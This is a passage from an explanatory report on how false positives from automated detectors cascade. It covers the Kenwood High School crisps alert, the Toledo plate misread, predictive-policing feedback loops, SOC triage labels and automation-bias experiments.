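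Partial copying does more damage than one might expect. In the table below, the second detector copies the first in some share of cases and judges the rest independently. Both detectors have the sensitivity and false-positive rate given above, and both have flagged the case.

| Share of cases copied | Second flag multiplies the odds by | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
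| 1% | 48 | 32% |
| 10% | 8.4 | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.8% |
| All | 1 | 1.0% |

If a second detector copies the first detector's flag in 10% of cases, the second flag loses more than nine-tenths of its value as evidence. When the first flag is false, an independent detector would repeat the error 0.9% of the time, while one that copies 10% of the time would repeat it nearly 11% of the time, about twelve times as often.

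The same calculation applies to detectors that work separately but tend to make the same mistakes. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may both see a gun because the photograph is misleading. A second opinion adds as much as the first row of the table assumes only if it comes from a source that could have contradicted the first, such as a second camera at a different angle.

### Suspicion by association

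A false flag can also spread from one person or machine to others connected with it, often through a shared internet address. A mobile network may put many customers behind one address, and a home connection's address may pass to a different household within days. If one customer's infected computer puts an address on a blocklist, websites that use the list may block everyone who shares the address now or receives it next.

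In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), Sivaramakrishnan Ramanathan and colleagues examined 151 public blocklists and found reused addresses on more than half of them. A listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users or last as long as 44 days. The original flag may have been correct in these cases, but it became false when someone else started using the address.

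A false flag can spread much faster through contacts. In its 2014 report on the collection of American phone records, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, calculated that if every phone number has 75 new contacts, the contacts of one suspect's contacts come to 5,625 numbers. One more step takes the total past 420,000. Analysts did not treat all those people as suspects, but a single starting number opened all their call records to examination.

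Most of this suspicion has little basis when the starting flag is weak. Suppose that a real attacker's contacts are ten times as likely as other people to be attackers, and that a flag has the 1.4% precision of Axelsson's worse case. A flagged person's contacts are then only about 13% more likely than other people to be attackers, because 98.6% of flagged people are harmless and knowing them adds no risk. A system that treats the flag as certain would rate those contacts as ten times as likely.

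Watchlists spread an error further because many agencies use them. In November 2004, an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport the following January. The agent learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013. In his 2014 ruling on her case, Judge William Alsup compared such an entry to a bad credit report that never goes away, because it can spread through the government's linked databases. A person made the original error in this case, but a detector's false flag can spread the same way if it enters such a list.

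### Kenwood High School

The fourth way a cascade grows is that each person who relays an alert passes on a little less of the doubt. A detector's score becomes a picture labelled as a possible gun, then a phone call about a gun, and then a dispatcher's report of an armed person. This can happen without anyone lying or being especially careless, because a short message has little space for caveats and the person who receives it may assume that someone earlier has checked. It happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, and official records show the alert's progress almost minute by minute.

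The county's school system began using Omnilert's gun detector in 2023. The software examines images from existing cameras, more than 7,000 of them according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Maryland's inspector general for education later put the number at 9,500, according to The Baltimore Banner. When the software finds an object that looks enough like a firearm, Omnilert's staff review the image and pass it to the school system, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The school system's safety office then either validates the alert and calls the police or cancels it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only for their information.

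On the evening of 20 October, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was outside the school with three friends, waiting for a lift home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos crisps. The school system gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police department officer who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
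- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local police station.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers arrived with guns drawn. Body-camera footage shows them handcuffing and searching the pupils, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. The officers found no weapon.

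The inspector general's report explains much of what happened between the cancellation and the principal's call. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that anyone zooming in on the pupil's hand on a phone could easily miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff, and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

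She also seems to have been less certain than the police report suggested. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an article by the technology site Ars Technica, reports that she acknowledged in her message to the resource officer that the object might not be a weapon. By the time the first patrol car arrived, the report was of a person with a weapon. If this second-hand account is right, the doubt was lost within six minutes, over two or three messages.

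Nothing after 7:06 added evidence. The principal was looking at the image that the safety officials had already dismissed, and the resource officer was relying on the principal. The police department had taken part in the cancellation. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the department, according to the inspector general, and Omnilert says that every recipient also received the cancellation. The department therefore had the correction while it was sending officers to the school.

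Accounts of the original error differ. Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an object extending slightly beyond his fingers. The inspector general also found no bias in the system, on the grounds that it assesses objects and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather disagrees, and he asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white. That question concerns the principal's decision, which the finding about the software does not cover.

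#### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, two school officials and police officers. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, their complaint alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating, that Omnilert's staff approved it, and that the three officials who cancelled it had recognised a bag of crisps. The principal then allegedly sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it, and dispatchers sent officers at 7:21 p.m. According to WMAR-2 News, the suit claims that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, reports that the students also claim the school system had no standards or protocols to protect pupils from false alerts.

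No court has ruled on any of this. The lawsuit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general's report says she had not seen it. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the search, but the school system's timeline and Omnilert both put it before the police were called. Omnilert has said it is sorry for what the students went through and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

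If the alert did carry a 90% rating, a reader could easily have taken it for a 90% chance of a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required contacting the police. Unless highly rated alerts were far more reliable than the rest, the real chance of a gun was very small.

The lawsuit restates this finding as a claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, as WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports. The two claims differ slightly. An alert about a police officer's own pistol, for example, would require no police response, but it would be a benign trigger rather than a false positive because the detector would be right.

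The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. At that rate, each of the 165 schools that Matthews lists would average about one every two weeks, and each camera would average one every 19 to 26 months, depending on which camera count is right. Nearly all of these alarms are a flood in the sense used above. In 2025, for example, police responded to an AI report of a possible gun at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, and found no threat, according to a Patch article in the AI Incident Database. The alarm at Kenwood did not cause that one, and a better cancellation process at Kenwood would not have prevented it.

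### Brandon Upchurch's arrest

The principal at Kenwood did not see the text message that contained the contrary evidence, but in Toledo, Ohio, the contrary evidence was on the road in front of the officer.

On 11 April 2024, a number-plate reader alerted Toledo police to a possible stolen vehicle. Officers stopped a red Dodge Ram pickup, according to a police report described by WTOL, a local television station. The stolen vehicle was a tan Chevrolet Malibu, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*. MotorBiscuit's *Dodge Ram License Plate Misread by Flock AI*, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that the camera had misread a 7 as a 2. News outlets give plate numbers that differ by more than that one digit, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

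According to the police report, the driver, Brandon Upchurch, repeatedly refused orders to get out. Black Enterprise reported that an officer released a police dog on him while he was kneeling. Officers then began to doubt that they had the right vehicle, and one said, "Now I know it's not the plate." The police still charged Upchurch with resisting arrest.

That charge shows how a cascade can continue after the original flag is disproved. The suspicion of theft proved unfounded, but the stop had led to a new accusation that didn't depend on the plate. Someone who later sees only the arrest record may take it as a separate reason to suspect Upchurch. He and the police give different accounts of whether he resisted, but he would not have been arrested without the misreading.

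An internal inquiry found that the officer's use of the dog was within the department's guidelines. The department reprimanded him for failing to "visually verify the license plate", WTOL reported. Upchurch sued and later agreed to a settlement.

Checking a flagged plate with a dispatcher can give false reassurance. In San Francisco in 2009, a police camera misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus. The officers with the camera could not see the plate clearly, so they radioed in the camera's reading. The dispatcher correctly confirmed that this number belonged to a wanted vehicle, a GMC truck, but that was no evidence that the camera had read Green's plate correctly. Another officer then stopped Green at gunpoint without checking the whole plate. In 2014 a federal appeals court allowed her lawsuit to go ahead, holding that a jury could find the stop unjustified.

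Facial recognition can produce the same kind of false confirmation when police put the matched person's photograph in a line-up, because the software tends to pick people who resemble the suspect, as lawyers argue in ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*.

### Stopping a cascade

People can interrupt a cascade by recording where each flag came from, letting old flags expire, and sending corrections to everyone who received the original. The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect.

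A record of origin lets the recipient count sources instead of flags. If ten antivirus verdicts trace to one engine, they count once. In the 1992 model, wrong choices persist because people see only what others chose, and showing them the underlying signals would solve the problem. That result is mathematical, and Zhu and colleagues' measurements support it only by showing that verdicts often overlap. Neither the model nor the measurements show that a busy analyst would use a record of origin. STIX, the standard format for sharing information about computer threats between organisations, already has optional fields for who created an entry and how confident they were. The officer in Toledo knew his information came from a plate reader but did not check the plate, as the department expected him to.

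An expiry date removes a false flag even if nobody notices the mistake. Ramanathan and colleagues' blocklist study gives the best support for using one, because a listing that lasts 44 days will often outlast the reason for it. Shorter listings would spare some of those users, though the study did not test this. They would also discard useful information. The Illinois attacker's address had set off five alerts in the month before the break-in, and a system that deleted addresses after a few days would have lost some of them. The right period depends on how quickly the facts change. It may be days for an internet address, but it is a few minutes for a picture of a boy holding something outside a school. At Kenwood, only 13 minutes passed between the alert and the principal's report.

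Kenwood shows why sending a correction is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation. The chance that at least one person misses it is 14% with three recipients and 54% with 15. This supports the inspector general's advice to review how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format. An app can also show an alert's current status, while a text message stays as it was sent. A screenshot, like the one the lawsuit alleges the principal took, would not update either.

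People may continue to believe a report after reading a correction. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert tested this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a cupboard contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson. A notice that identifies the object as a bag of crisps should therefore work better than one that only cancels the alert, although the experiment did not involve decisions about whether to send armed police.

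Once a record has spread, someone has to trace the copies. In Ibrahim's case, it took nine years and a lawsuit before the judge ordered the government to search its watchlists and related records and to remove or correct every reference to the mistaken entry.

Baltimore County's school system has relied mainly on training. It told administrators to take concerns directly to senior safety or school officials, and it says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It also told investigators that principals received training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because there were no attendance records.

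## How flags shape the data that later detectors learn from

A false flag can affect later detectors even after it is corrected if it enters the records that developers use to build them. Flags determine where people look, and people mostly record findings where they have looked. Developers then train or tune a detector on those findings, and its flags direct people back to the same places, creating a feedback loop.

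Every finding in the loop may be true. If two streets have the same amount of crime and police patrol only one, the ten offences they discover there are real, but they do not show that the street has more crime than the other. A loop that starts from a false flag is still a false-positive cascade, because the later findings depend on the flag.

### The urn model

Predictive policing uses software that forecasts crime to decide where officers patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this practice with an urn of coloured balls, a standard mathematical tool for studying chance events that become more likely each time they happen.

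One officer covers two districts, A and B, and each ball in the urn stands for a past incident in one of them. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district where that incident happened. She adds another ball for that district only if she discovers an incident there.

Suppose the districts have equal crime and start with one ball each. The table shows one possible run, omitting days when she discovers nothing.

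| Incidents discovered | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One, in A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Two, both in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Three, all in A | 4 | 1 | 80% |

She discovers the first incident in one district or the other by chance, but that discovery makes her more likely to find the next one in the same district. The probability that the first three incidents all come from one district is 50%, compared with 25% if she chose a district by coin toss each morning.

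The split of patrols between the districts eventually settles at a random level, with odds that depend only on the starting balls. With one ball each, every split is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With ten balls each, the split ends between 40% and 60% about 63% of the time. A longer history reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias in the old records. If the urn starts with 30 balls for A and 10 for B, A will keep getting 75% of the patrols on average, even though the districts have equal crime.

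Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even when a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering an incident in district B and a 10% chance in district A. In proportion to those rates, B should get about 52% of the patrols. But in their model, patrols are assigned by drawing balls from an urn, and discovered incidents add new ones. If B already has 60% of the balls, the next ball added is for B 62.3% of the time, and if B has 90%, the next is for B 90.8% of the time. Each new ball therefore tends to raise B's share, which can't settle below 100%.

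"Eventually" can mean a very long time, however. If the urn starts with one ball for each district and follows its average path, B reaches 90% of the balls only after about 35 billion incidents. If B has twice as much crime as A, it takes about 90 incidents. For nearly equal districts, the starting records and early luck therefore matter far more in practice than the final result. The mix of balls changes faster if old incidents are dropped from the urn, because new ones then make up a larger share of the total.

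Ensign and colleagues simulated such an urn using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The district with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, and the district with the second most started with 379. Based on the estimated crime rates, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%. Its share also moved towards 100% when they paired it with a district that started with seven balls, although it should have received 61.0%.

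Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols when it is paired with the runner-up and 66% when it is paired with the quieter district. Those errors are fairly small, but the formula assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they actually had.

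### Correcting for where officers looked

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard a larger share of the incidents discovered in places that officers visit more often. Suppose district A gets 900 patrols, district B gets 100, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering an incident. Officers will record about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The correction discards 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, leaving about nine in each, which reflects the districts' equal rates of incidents per patrol. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

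Police could apply this correction without changing the forecasting software, since it only filters the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol, a commercial program whose developers had published their algorithm. In 300 simulated years, uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right shares. Corrected forecasts stayed near the right shares but were still noisy.

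The correction discards 82 of the 100 incidents in the example above. Weighting the incidents instead would keep them all, but B's estimate would still rest on ten. If B got no patrols, it would have no incidents to weight. The method also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice a crime in either district, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail without that assumption.

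### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). To compare police records with drug use, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and estimated its drug use from a national health survey. The estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as other parts of Oakland.

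Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted black people for extra policing at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, with no feedback involved, because the simulated patrols added nothing to them.

To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added the extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest of the city then grew.

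The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, points out that the study did not use predictions from a working police deployment. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. HRDAG, the human-rights research group where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was useful because health surveys provide a separate measure of it. HRDAG adds that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates. This is true of the effect's direction, but its size depends on the assumed 20%, which the study did not measure.

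### Patrols in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a field trial. The Markup describes the work as research by PredPol's founders. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the other days, without officers knowing which had done so.

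| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for an unequal number of days. Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but its boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime stayed about the same or fell. Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. But there were few arrests inside the boxes, so the trial can't rule out a real difference of a few percentage points. In Southwest, black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's.

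The trial is good evidence that replacing the analyst with this algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop between patrols and crime data. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so patrols had less influence on its data than they would have had on drug arrest data. Each division also switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days. If patrols distorted the crime records, both kinds of map could have reflected the distortion, and comparing them would not reveal it. Semsar and colleagues note that the researchers did not study the effects of long-term use.

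Brantingham and colleagues accept that analysts' patrols might themselves lead to biased arrests, and that the results might be worse if the algorithm learned from arrests or from crimes that police have more discretion over. In their data, police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, so training the algorithm on arrests would have made the same places look even more criminal.

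Replacing the algorithm with a simpler method does not necessarily remove the loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing with Baltimore's crime records and compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where past crimes cluster. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, though by some measures its bias grew faster. When the methods learned from all types of crime, patrols in some simulations drifted towards white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The urn model allows drift in either direction because the starting records influence which district gains patrols.

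### Analysts' decisions as training labels

In a security operations center, triage models learn from analysts' decisions to close or escalate alerts. This feedback loop can hide real threats as well as produce false flags.

Suppose a rule fires whenever someone uses a remote-administration tool, and it fires 1,000 times in a month. The company's own technicians trigger 995 of the alerts, and an intruder triggers five. An analyst who has come to regard the rule as noise closes all 1,000 as harmless. A model trained on her decisions learns to close such alerts automatically. If its developers test it against her decisions, it will appear to be right every time, even though it misses all five alerts about the intruder. Analysts no longer see these alerts once the model closes them, so nobody supplies the labels that could correct it.

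Collecting more of her decisions would not help. Many methods for handling bad labels assume that errors occur independently, so that correct labels can outweigh them. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a paper on searching computer memory for malware, distinguishes independent errors from cases in which the available evidence contradicts a "benign" label. It proposes recording how well the evidence supports each label and keeping contradicted examples out of the strictest set of harmless training examples. The contradicting evidence may itself be a false flag, such as one triggered by security software that behaves like malware, so it justifies checking the label but not reversing it.

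One labelling habit can affect many labels because alerts are so repetitive. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) evaluated triage methods on 74,909 alerts labelled by analysts, but found only 503 distinct patterns in the test set. They therefore mainly ranked groups of similar alerts instead of treating each alert as a separate test.

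### Triage models in use

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a triage model at the security company Sophos that learns continuously from the company's analysts. The model scores each alert partly by what analysts recently did with alerts of the same kind, or with alerts about the same account or machine. An alert immediately gets the label "benign" if an analyst does not place it in an investigation. Over six months, the model helped process about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them automatically, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

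That saves a lot of work, but the model's main task is to predict whether an analyst would investigate, so closing an attack that analysts habitually dismiss counts as a correct prediction. The opposite mistake can spread too. If an analyst wrongly marks one of a user's logins as malicious, the user's next alerts may score higher even though nobody has learned anything new about the user. Turcotte and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since a compromised account is likely to cause more trouble. Fast learning also lets analysts correct a mistake quickly, if they still see the alerts.

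Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, used analysts' decisions to rewrite the instructions that a language model follows during triage. For each of four types of alert in a company's SOC, they accepted only instructions that escalated every alert the analysts had escalated in a set of 100 past alerts. They then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The system caught every alert the analysts had escalated for three types, but only 80.7% of them for the fourth. One test set contained just five escalated alerts, so a perfect score on it would be weak evidence.

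Chen and colleagues say that the analysts' decisions reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk, not a universal ground truth. The 80.7% therefore measures agreement with those analysts, and the share of real attacks caught could be higher or lower.

Doubt can also disappear when people turn decisions into labels. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a group of cooperating language-model agents on records of past SOC investigations. By the paper's calculation, the group's false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. The records have a category for alerts with too little evidence to decide, but the simpler two-way score counts these alerts as "non-actionable", the same as those an analyst found to be harmless.

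Analysts' feedback can also overrepresent threats. *Carbon Filter* (2024), which describes another triage system, reports that its feedback leaned heavily towards malicious alerts because of how alerts were selected for review. A model that treated those proportions as representative would overestimate the base rate and raise too many flags.

None of these results isolates the effect of the loop. Doing that would require following a model through repeated retraining and checking its decisions against outcomes that analysts' earlier labels had not influenced. Field evidence of any kind is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their review had tested a system in production.

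Ensign and colleagues' correction would help only partly in a SOC. Developers could give more weight to decisions about alerts that analysts rarely see, but if the model closes every alert of some type, there are no analyst decisions to weight, so someone has to review a sample of the closed alerts. Chen and colleagues' design includes such reviews, and a single missed threat in the sample triggers a rewrite of the instructions from recent records. But if those records include closures that no one checked, the system will be learning from its own decisions.

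## What overreliance is and why it arises

A triage model trained on an analyst's decisions picks up her habits, including any habit of accepting a detector's output without checking it. But her decisions alone do not show whether she relied on the detector too much, because that depends on how reliable the detector was and what else she could have found out.

### Matching reliance to reliability

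Reliance is appropriate when the weight a person gives to a flag matches the flag's reliability. In the earlier example of copied flags, the odds of a threat started at 1 to 10,000, and the first flag multiplied them by 100, raising the chance to about 1%. An analyst who puts the chance at 50% is overrelying on the flag, because she has treated it as if it multiplied the odds by 10,000. If she puts the chance at 0.1%, she is underrelying, because that would be right only if the flag multiplied the odds by 10.

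This standard applies to what the analyst believes. Her actions should also depend on how much harm each kind of error would do, so investigating a flag with a 1% chance of being correct is not overreliance if missing a real threat would do enough harm.

Agreeing with a detector is not a fault in itself. Suppose a detector's verdicts are right 95% of the time and the analyst has nothing else to go on. She will be right 95% of the time if she always agrees, but only 90.5% of the time if she overrules a random 5% of its verdicts to show that she is using her own judgment.

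A reviewer who always agrees with a detector is making a mistake if she could easily look up better evidence and doesn't. So a reviewer who agrees 98% of the time may be overrelying on the detector or using it well. To tell which, researchers need cases in which the detector was wrong and the reviewer could have found out.

### One analyst and one alert

Several other habits look like overreliance. Suppose an analyst named Ruth is working the night shift when a detector flags an accounts clerk's 2 a.m. login as a likely account takeover. The flag is false. The clerk is working late on a new laptop, which the company's equipment register lists under the clerk's name. Ruth can check the register in a minute.

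If Ruth suspends the account without opening the register, she shows automation bias, because she has relied on the detector's result instead of checking for herself. Complacency starts earlier, and means not watching closely enough because a system usually works. Ruth is supposed to read a nightly list of new devices, but she stopped months ago because the detector catches most bad logins, so she doesn't know about the clerk's laptop.

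Anchoring means staying too close to a starting figure. Suppose the detector gives the login a score of 90 out of 100. Ruth finds the laptop in the register but lowers her own estimate only to 60, when the evidence supports something near zero. A colleague's guess of 90 could have had the same effect. Confirmation bias means looking mainly for evidence that fits what one already suspects. Ruth would show this bias if she searched for failed logins earlier in the week, which would support a takeover, but never opened the register, which could clear the clerk. She could make the same mistake with her own hunch and no detector.

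Alert fatigue can lead to the opposite decision. This is Ruth's 150th alert of the night, nearly all the others were false alarms, and she closes it after a glance. She happens to be right, but she would have closed a real takeover just as quickly.

Researchers divide the mistakes that come from overreliance into two kinds. Ruth makes an error of commission if she suspends the clerk's account because of the false flag. She makes an error of omission if the detector doesn't flag an intruder's login and she misses a record that she would have noticed without a detector to depend on. When language models triage alerts, a mistake can have features of both kinds. If a model marks a real takeover as harmless and Ruth closes the alert, she has followed wrong advice, as in an error of commission, but she has also missed a threat, as in an error of omission.

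### Students with an automated aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error by giving half of a group an automated aid and comparing the two halves on the same events. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results.

Eighty students each completed eight short flights on a simple simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

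| What the aid did | Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The unaided group's 6.0 follows from the totals. These students received no false instructions, so they had none to follow.)

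Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges and the map. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen.

Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the six events the aid missed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid gave five more correct responses. They gave 11 more on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events the aid got wrong. If students had kept responding to it in the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong about roughly one event in five, though people might well treat a worse aid differently. With many threat detectors, far more than one in five flags are wrong.

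The students underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it, so correcting people's opinion of a detector may do little to change how they use it. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

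Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

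In a study of pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some of them remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. If analysts do the same, a report on a false positive could list supporting evidence that never existed, and the next reader would have no reason to doubt it.

Aviation Today lists several explanations the researchers proposed. People prefer the option that takes the least thought, they make less effort when they share a task, and they tend to treat a computer as an authority. The students' answers about responsibility fit the second explanation, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish among the three.

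### Rare threats and silent detectors

A reliable detector makes the threats it misses harder to find. Suppose one login in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 90% of hostile logins and 1% of harmless ones. About one unflagged login in 10,000 is then hostile. Checking unflagged logins less carefully is partly sensible, but people are also bad at finding things that rarely appear.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this without any detector in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of objects, roughly imitating a baggage X-ray. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on reading mammograms, people were about four times as likely to miss a tool when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did.

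The effect seems to grow as targets become even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

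Researchers disagree about the cause. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row may start pressing the key before they have finished looking, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that this explains the effect in some circumstances. People may also demand more evidence before they report something rare. That would be reasonable if all mistakes were equally serious, but missing a knife is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

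These results also apply to the alerts that an analyst does examine. At the 1.4% precision in Axelsson's worse case, only about one flag in 70 is real, so real threats are nearly as rare among the flags as tools were in Wolfe and colleagues' harder condition. An analyst who opens every alert could still overlook some of the real ones. But SOC analysts mostly read records rather than search pictures, so the size of the effect may differ.

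### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

After many false alarms, people may ignore a real one, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would stop trusting alarms once about half of them were false.

Air traffic controllers provide a good test because their software warns them when two aircraft are getting too close, and radar records show what they did next. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the records around 497 alerts, 47% of them false, which is very close to Axelsson's limit. If controllers behaved as he assumed, those at facilities with more false alerts should have ignored more of the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. They did neither, and their aircraft came too close to each other no more often.

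The likely reason is that controllers were not depending on the alerts. They watch the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded. An analyst like Ruth usually knows nothing about a login until the alert arrives. She may need ten minutes or more to find out whether the alert is real, so a false one burdens her much more than it does a controller, who may need only a glance.

The share of false alerts may matter too. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines a system over West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts when false ones are frequent. Wickens and colleagues' results do not rule this out, since about half of the alerts they studied were true. But people sometimes respond even after a very long record of false alarms. The principal of Kenwood High School reported the alert about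 Taki Allen although very few of the gun detector's alerts had ever needed the police.

### Confident descriptions

Most of these experiments tested students or pilots in one country. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times and received no advice in about one round in nine.

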